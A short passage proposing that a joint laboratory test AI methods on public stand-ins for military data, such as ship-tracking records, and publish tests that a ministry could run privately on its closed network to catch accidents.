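The joint laboratory could fine-tune models on public stand-ins for military data, such as commercial ship-tracking records, and try its methods on them. It could then publish the tests in a form that a ministry could run on its own closed network. The ministry could fix any problems it found without telling anyone. This would make its partners somewhat safer from accidents, though they would not know whether it had run the tests.
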